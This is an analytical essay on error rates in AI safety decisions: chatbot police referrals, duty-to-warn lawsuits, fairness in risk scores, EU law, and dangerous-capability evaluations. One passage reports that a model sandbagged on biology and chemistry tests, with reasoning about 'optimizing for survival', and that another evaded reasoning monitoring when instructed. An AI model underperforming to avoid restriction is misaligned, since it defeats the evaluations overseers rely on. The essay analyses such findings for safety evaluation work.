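Before the change, OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. In a post on 30 October 2026, it reported over 200 referrals for the third quarter alone (Rijo 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*; Constantin 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). That is at least 27 to 53 times the earlier quarterly rate, if the two figures count the same thing. They may not, since the first comes from unnamed insiders and the second from the company.

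OpenAI says the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo points out that the post doesn't give the countries, the number of arrests or charges, the split between threats to individuals and broader plots, or figures for earlier quarters. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that outsiders can't check the total.

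The increase in referrals could come from a lower threshold, better detection, more users or more violent conversations. It also doesn't show how many referrals were right. Suppose OpenAI used to make 20 referrals a year, ten of them about people who would have attacked, and now makes 800. If 400 of those are right, precision is still 50% and OpenAI finds 40 times as many dangerous people. If 20 are right, precision has fallen to 2.5% and OpenAI finds twice as many.

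OpenAI's post links to two news reports as support. One concerns a cyberstalking case in Florida. In the other, OpenAI passed information to the FBI about a man in Brazil who had allegedly discussed killing his son and attacking police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life if the man had a real plan, but if he didn't, it was a false alarm that harmed him far more than a refused request harms a user. Measuring success by the number of arrests would count this case as a success, even though nobody can yet tell whether he had a real plan.

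Better outcome data would help, though they would not settle how many attacks the referrals prevent. Suppose 1% of people near the referral threshold would attack if not referred, and a referral halves that risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a researcher would need to follow about 4,700 referred people and as many similar people who were not referred. At 200 referrals a quarter, collecting the referred group would take almost six years. A developer could not ethically leave people unreported just to create a comparison group, so the researcher would have to use cases that fell slightly below the threshold.

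Smaller steps would still be useful. OpenAI could publish how often the police found a weapon or a concrete plan, and how often they closed a case without action. It could also have a second group of reviewers reread a random sample of the cases the first group dismissed. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 and every six months after, but it has not committed to including any of these figures.

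Researchers can also start from known attacks and look for earlier warnings. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* describes a list of over 30 mass-casualty cases in which AI allegedly helped the perpetrator, although its summary gets the month of the Tumbler Ridge attack wrong. Researchers can use such a list to find misses, but it leaves out everyone who wrote similar things and did no harm, so they can't use it to calculate precision.

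### The duty to warn

According to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), OpenAI faced 38 lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge in one California federal court by September 2026. Families filed the first seven in April, and 30 more followed on 2 September. The province of British Columbia and the local school board sued on 21 September to recover public costs, including policing, health care and a new school.

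The province's first claim is that OpenAI negligently failed to warn the police. The claim relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 decision in which California's highest court held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. No court has extended this duty to an AI company. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued in November that it should not have to meet a therapist's standard.

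The evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew is also incomplete. British Columbia's attorney general said the company had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). A US court later rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*). The logs should help outsiders judge how strong the warning was.

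The argument for a duty is that a developer may be the only party that has seen a threat, and potential victims can't protect themselves against one they don't know about. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a duty would not have required more surveillance, since employees had already read the conversations and some wanted to call the police.

The comparison with therapists is weaker on base rates. If one in 1,000 patients were dangerous, a therapist with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would be right in about 47% of warnings, compared with 0.9% for the developer with ten dangerous people per million users. A therapist also knows the patient and can ask further questions. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, argues that a psychiatrist forms an opinion of the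 speaker during a conversation, while an AI system just has the conversation, so a developer needs a separate system to detect threats.

Leyton-Brown expects a lower standard to flag more innocent people. He cites parents who came under suspicion for photographing their child in the bath, and travellers who struggled to get their names off no-fly lists. OpenAI's lawyers reportedly argued for more privacy, and the company noted that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. A visit can also turn dangerous if someone is in a mental health crisis or the officers expect the person to be armed.

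Liability could make this problem worse. If courts make developers pay for failing to report attackers but not for wrongly reporting innocent people, developers would have a financial reason to report far more people than is good for the public. Limiting the duty to report to cases that trained reviewers already consider serious would reduce this incentive, though a company worried about liability might classify more cases as serious.

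People who fear being reported may also stop talking. If two of the ten dangerous users in a million keep their plans to themselves, a classifier that catches 90% of the others catches only 72% of all ten. Harmless users with violent thoughts may lose a place to discuss them or hear about professional help. In *Doing Their Duty*, Edwards (2014) compared US states before and after they gave therapists a duty to warn, and estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5%. This is indirect evidence at best, because states differ in many other ways and a chatbot is not a therapist, but it shows that such a duty could make people less safe.

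Developers can also respond in ways that do less damage if they have misjudged someone. OpenAI said in October that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when someone fixates on violence, and that the company might pause an account after several such chats. Since July, it has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Ending a chat therefore makes sense at a much lower probability of violence than referring someone to the police. In the Texas teenager's case, ChatGPT could have declined to act out the shooting without anyone predicting whether he would carry it out.

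### Error rates in different groups

Courts in the United States have used scores to judge people for much longer than AI developers have. Risk assessment tools estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and judges may consult them when deciding bail or sentences. Research on these tools has shown that some attractive definitions of fairness can't all be met at once.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, starts from an identity that follows from the definitions of the error rates. For any group,

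false-alarm rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall.

If two groups have different base rates, at least one of precision, recall and the false-alarm rate must also differ between them, unless the classifier is perfect or catches nobody. Retraining the classifier cannot remove this constraint.

Suppose group 1 has 20 dangerous people per million and group 2 has 10. The table shows what happens when a developer makes two of the three measures equal.

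| Equal in both groups | Measure that differs | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (90%) and false-alarm rate (0.1%) | Precision | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Recall (90%) and precision (0.9%) | False-alarm rate | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Precision (0.9%) and false-alarm rate (0.1%) | Recall | 45% | 90% |

In the second row, a harmless member of group 1 is twice as likely to get a police visit as a harmless member of group 2, although a flagged person is equally likely to be a threat in either group.

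This conflict lay behind a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) examined scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked which defendants faced new charges within two years. The table counts a medium or high score as a flag.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
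| False-alarm rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Miss rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |

ProPublica called COMPAS biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a medium or high score. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both descriptions fit the data, because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and with similar precision for both groups, the error rates had to differ.

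The base rates may be wrong, because the data record arrests and charges, and the police do not catch everyone equally often. If they patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will appear to reoffend more than others who behave the same way. Referrals from chat services could create a similar loop. If a classifier mistakes one group's slang for threats, the police will visit more of its members, find more unrelated offences and seem to confirm that the group is dangerous.

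Applying one cost ratio to everyone doesn't avoid the conflict, even with perfect data. With well-calibrated scores, one ratio gives one threshold, so two people with the same probability of attacking get the same treatment. But more members of group 1 will usually exceed the threshold, and its harmless members will have a higher false-alarm rate.

If the developer instead gives both groups the same recall and false-alarm rate, the groups are at the same point on the same curve. By the slope formula given earlier, the implied cost ratio is then twice as high for group 2, because its base rate is half as large. The developer would be accepting twice as many wrongful visits for each attack prevented in group 2. Someone has to decide whether equal treatment means the same threshold for each person or the same risk of a false alarm for each group's harmless members.

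A single ratio also treats false alarms as equally harmful to everyone. A police visit may embarrass one person, endanger another's immigration status and cause someone else to lose their job. A developer could require stronger evidence when a visit is likely to do more harm, but it would need sensitive information about its users, and attackers could claim to be vulnerable. Developers usually don't know their users' ethnicity or health, so they can't easily measure error rates for these groups either. Each group would also contain very few confirmed attackers, so comparing recall between groups would be almost impossible.

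### Legal limits in Europe

Two European laws restrict scores for people, though neither forbids a developer to report a threat.

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a criminal offence, if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. Nobody may sell such a system, put it into service for this purpose or use it. The ban covers private companies as well as the police. It can also apply to companies outside the EU if they place such a system on the EU market or if people use its output there.

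The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a criminal activity, when that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. The Act's preamble lists characteristics that can't justify a prediction on their own, such as nationality, place of residence, debt and type of car.

A system that scored users as future attackers from their age, location and hours of use would therefore probably be illegal. A message containing a target, a date and a photograph of a weapon is a much better basis for a referral, because it is something the user did. The difficult cases fall between these two. A long violent role-play, for example, is a verifiable fact but may not be linked to any crime. The more a system infers from it about the user's personality, the closer it comes to the ban. The looser referral standard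 makes such cases more common because it no longer requires a stated target, means and timing. Human review helps a developer in these cases, as long as the reviewer considers evidence beyond the score.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions rather than predictions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

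Automatically ending one chat is unlikely to affect a person significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. An automatic ban might, if the person depends on the account for work. A police referral easily could, but under OpenAI's procedure trained staff review a flag before any referral, so Article 22 would not normally apply. It could still apply if staff approved every flag without really examining it, because their review would then have no influence on the decision.

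A developer doesn't necessarily avoid the rule by passing a score to someone else. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A developer who sent the police only a risk score might face a similar argument. Once the police process the data to prevent or investigate crime, a separate EU directive applies, with its own restrictions on automated decisions.

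## Judging whether a model has a dangerous capability

A capability test works like a classifier that scores whole models. If a model scores above a threshold, the developer restricts it by adding safeguards, limiting access or delaying the release. A miss means clearing a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, and a false alarm means restricting one that could not.

### A handful of decisions

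A developer judges only a few new models a year, while a misuse classifier may process a million exchanges a day. Each model is usually more capable than the last, so the share of past models that were dangerous is not a usable base rate for the next one.

The developer can't count its errors either. If it wrongly clears a model, the mistake may go unnoticed because nobody tries to exploit the model. If it restricts a model and no attack follows, it can't tell whether the restriction prevented one, as with a police visit. Even if every release without a disaster proved that the developer was right to clear the model, 20 such releases would show only, with 95% confidence, that the rate of wrong clearances is below about 14%.

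OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company classifies its models and calls for tests with "high precision and high recall". Its main text gives no figure for either. To measure recall, OpenAI would need a set of models it already knew to be dangerous.

OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous capability. In biology, a model is "High" if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and "Critical" if, for example, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, which are scores that indicate a model may have reached a level. A group of senior staff then recommends a verdict or asks for deeper study.

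### "Cannot rule out" as a cost rule

The cost-based threshold still applies to a single decision. If wrongly clearing a model is 20 times as bad as wrongly restricting it, the developer should restrict it when the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. If the restrictions would prevent only half of the harm, the threshold rises to about 9.1%. The developer has to estimate the probability by judgement, because there are no past cases to calculate it from.

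OpenAI has never published a ratio for how bad a wrongful clearance is compared with a wrongful restriction, but its wording implies that it considers a wrongful clearance worse. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in biology, while saying it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It used almost the same wording for GPT-5. A developer who waited until the probability of a dangerous capability reached 95% would be treating a wrongful restriction as 19 times as bad as a wrongful clearance. An OpenAI employee, quoted by Fortune (2025), called releasing ChatGPT agent without the safeguards for a High model "deeply irresponsible". NTI's *Risky Business* praised the ChatGPT agent classification as an example for other developers.

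OpenAI changed the wording slightly for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it "cannot rule out the possibility" that the model had reached that level. The phrase must mean that the probability is above some level that OpenAI hasn't stated. No test can reduce the probability to zero, so the rule taken literally would restrict every model, but OpenAI had cleared the previous version, GPT-5.2-Codex.

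OpenAI considers passing all three of its cyber tests necessary but not sufficient for High capability, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass them all. Requiring a pass on every test reduces false alarms but increases misses. If a dangerous model had a 90% chance of passing each test, and the results were independent, it would pass all three only 73% of the time.

The evidence for a difference between the two versions was also uneven. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2-Codex had lacked the necessary consistency. On CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI associates with consistency, the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%. Each model had three attempts at each of 34 challenges, so the gap is about three attempts and could easily be chance. The difference was much clearer on a simulated network, where the new model passed 12 of 15 scenarios and the old one passed eight. However, the new model solved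 none of the multi-stage scenarios in one test by Irregular, an outside security company.

### How little a clean test can show

Suppose that a model fails all ten attempts at a dangerous task. At 95% confidence, the test shows only that its true success rate is below about 26%. Rearranging the earlier formula for the number of cases a false-alarm budget needs gives the upper limit after n failures and no successes:

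1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A low success rate is less reassuring the more times an attacker can try. With a 1% success rate, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Making that many attempts may be realistic for hacking, where each one can take little time, but less so for laboratory work, where a failed attempt may waste months.

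OpenAI's simulated network partly accounts for this, because a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts would pass about 81% of the time.

The usual error bars can understate the uncertainty in a model's success rate. In the ChatGPT agent system card, OpenAI calculated intervals by repeatedly resampling the model's attempts, and warned that this can make them too narrow when there are few attempts and the success rate is near 0% or 100%. If a model fails all ten attempts, every resample also contains ten failures, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

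Outside tests can also be very small. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave ChatGPT agent ten biology questions that an earlier model, o3, usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. The 95% confidence interval for the agent's score is about 12% to 74%.

A test in which the model fails every attempt can still change the decision. If experts put the probability that a model is dangerous at 20%, and a dangerous model would succeed in 10% of attempts, ten failures lower that probability to about 8%, which is still above the 4.8% threshold. After 16 failures, it falls below the threshold and the developer can clear the model. If a dangerous model would succeed in only 2% of attempts, the developer needs 80 failures to clear it.

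This calculation assumes that the test gives the model a fair chance to succeed. Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance that the test would never reveal the capability, however often the developer ran it. Then the probability that the model is dangerous can't fall below about 7%, even if the model fails a million times, so the developer needs a different kind of test to clear it.

### Why tests miss capabilities

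Weak elicitation is one reason for such failures. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, with good prompts, suitable tools and a version that doesn't refuse. OpenAI therefore treats test results as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. During SecureBio's tests, ChatGPT agent apparently stopped doing long searches and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning. Its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's, which reflects the set-up more than the model's knowledge.

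A test may also leave out the skill that matters. Short hacking puzzles don't measure whether a model can plan a whole campaign. But a test that is easier than the real task tends to produce false alarms. OpenAI's simulated network is less cluttered than a real network and has no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might fail on a real one. Failing an easy test is therefore better evidence that a model is safe than failing a hard one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies this reasoning to a test in which models predict how mutations change a protein, a more constrained task than designing something new.

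Models may also recognise a test and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform without detection, the model succeeded. This shows that monitoring a model's reasoning can miss sandbagging, though it doesn't show how often Astra would sandbag without instructions. Repeating a test helps little if the model underperforms every time.

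Ordinary refusals can also make a capable model look harmless. OpenAI corrects for them by counting a refusal as a success. The table shows Astra's results on the four tests for the High level in biology.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
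| Practical knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra refused about 16 of 60 questions on the third test, and the correction moved it above the threshold. Nobody knows whether Astra would have answered those questions correctly. Using the correction therefore means accepting some false alarms to avoid misses. OpenAI concluded from the four tests that it should treat Astra as High "precautionarily".

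It also said that the last two tests may be saturated, meaning that they no longer distinguish between strong models. A test that every new model passes has the same fault as a classifier that flags everything. Astra passed none of the four current tests at the Critical level, but OpenAI said that the thresholds for three of them were hard to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. A bad threshold can cause a miss even if the test measures the right skill. Jin and colleagues avoid this difficulty in FUSE by using its scores only to rank models, but a developer deciding whether to release a model can't avoid it.

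### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic took a similar precaution in May 2025. It released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help with weapons.

Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons, according to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. In July 2026, Anthropic said of Claude Opus 5 that it would "treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities" but not CB-2. It later released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections, "treating it as having" CB-1 capabilities. This is a decision about safeguards, and Anthropic can make it without being sure that the model has those capabilities.

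The CB-2 decision puts the burden of proof on the other side. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If "much less clear" meant a 30% chance that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold, judging that it had not would make sense only if a miss were less than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

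This looks reckless for novel biological weapons, but the label mattered less than usual because Anthropic had restricted who could use Mythos 5 and blocked most biology questions on Fable 5. gentic.news reports that Anthropic introduced protective measures for both thresholds, regardless of the formal finding. A wrong label does less harm if the developer has already taken most of the precautions that the right label would require.

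The definition had also changed. The older CB-2 description concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one requires a model to replace world-leading specialists, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold seems harder to reach, because a model could help an expert team a great deal without replacing its best scientist. The help that Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could give might have met the older threshold. Changing the definition can therefore make it correct to clear a model that would previously have counted as dangerous.

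The evidence for the later Mythos 5.1 has the same weakness as all tests that find no dangerous capability. An independent review by MCNAIR found that Anthropic's conclusion depended mostly on the model's failures in exercises with experts and non-experts. In these exercises, the model lacked strategic judgement and expert-level ideas. Such exercises resemble real projects more closely than multiple-choice questions do, but they take so much of people's time that developers can run only a few.

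Anthropic's policy now puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, another page of the same online summary. This lets the company use evidence that no single test captures, but it also makes the decision harder to check. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's tests of autonomy are fully saturated and that the company is "going on vibes".

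### What a wrongful restriction costs

*Path to Astra* (2026) says that OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the model's safeguards. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI believes these restrictions were justified, but if a model is less dangerous than its developer fears, such limits keep a useful tool from people who repair software and provide little protection.

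The safeguards can also interrupt other work. OpenAI expected them to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that ChatGPT or Codex users may have to review a flagged action, while a task running through the API stops. One wrong decision about a model can therefore cause many false alarms for its users.

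The harm done by a wrongful finding depends on the capability level. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a High finding in biology requires safeguards before release, but a Critical finding requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A wrongful Critical finding therefore does much more harm, which would justify a higher threshold if misses were equally harmful at both levels. But a miss at the Critical level could also do far more damage.

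### Early warnings and further testing

Developers can reduce the risk of a miss by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a test score of 60, a new version could gain 8 points before the next test, and better elicitation after release could add another 5. The developer should then act at a score of 47. A wider margin catches more dangerous models but restricts more harmless ones.

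The response to an early warning can be modest. In its framework, OpenAI says it will start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding. gentic.news argues for intermediate warning levels because a threshold that is hard to measure tends to be judged "not crossed". With these levels, uncertain evidence would lead to some precautions instead of none.

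Further testing is worthwhile only if its result could change the decision. Take a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous, and count a wrongful restriction as 1 and a wrongful clearance as 20. Without more evidence, the developer should restrict the model, at an expected cost of 0.9. Now suppose that another test would catch 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 20% of harmless ones. If the developer follows its result, the expected cost falls to 0.38:

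0.9 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.38.

The test is worth 0.52 times as much as avoiding one wrongful restriction. If a wrongful restriction is as bad as a three-month delay, the developer should be willing to wait almost seven weeks for the result. But if the test catches only half of dangerous models, a clean result leaves a 6.5% chance that the model is dangerous, which is still above the 4.8% threshold for restricting it. The developer would then restrict the model whatever the result, so the test has no value for this decision.

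The developer can keep precautions in place while it tests, as OpenAI did with Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still called the evidence "preliminary".

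The later tests were more demanding. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In exercises led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

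OpenAI assigned the Critical level on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement. A working attack is much stronger evidence than a series of failures, because one success shows that a model has the capability. If Astra had failed these tests, OpenAI would still have had to decide how many failures would justify lifting the precautions.
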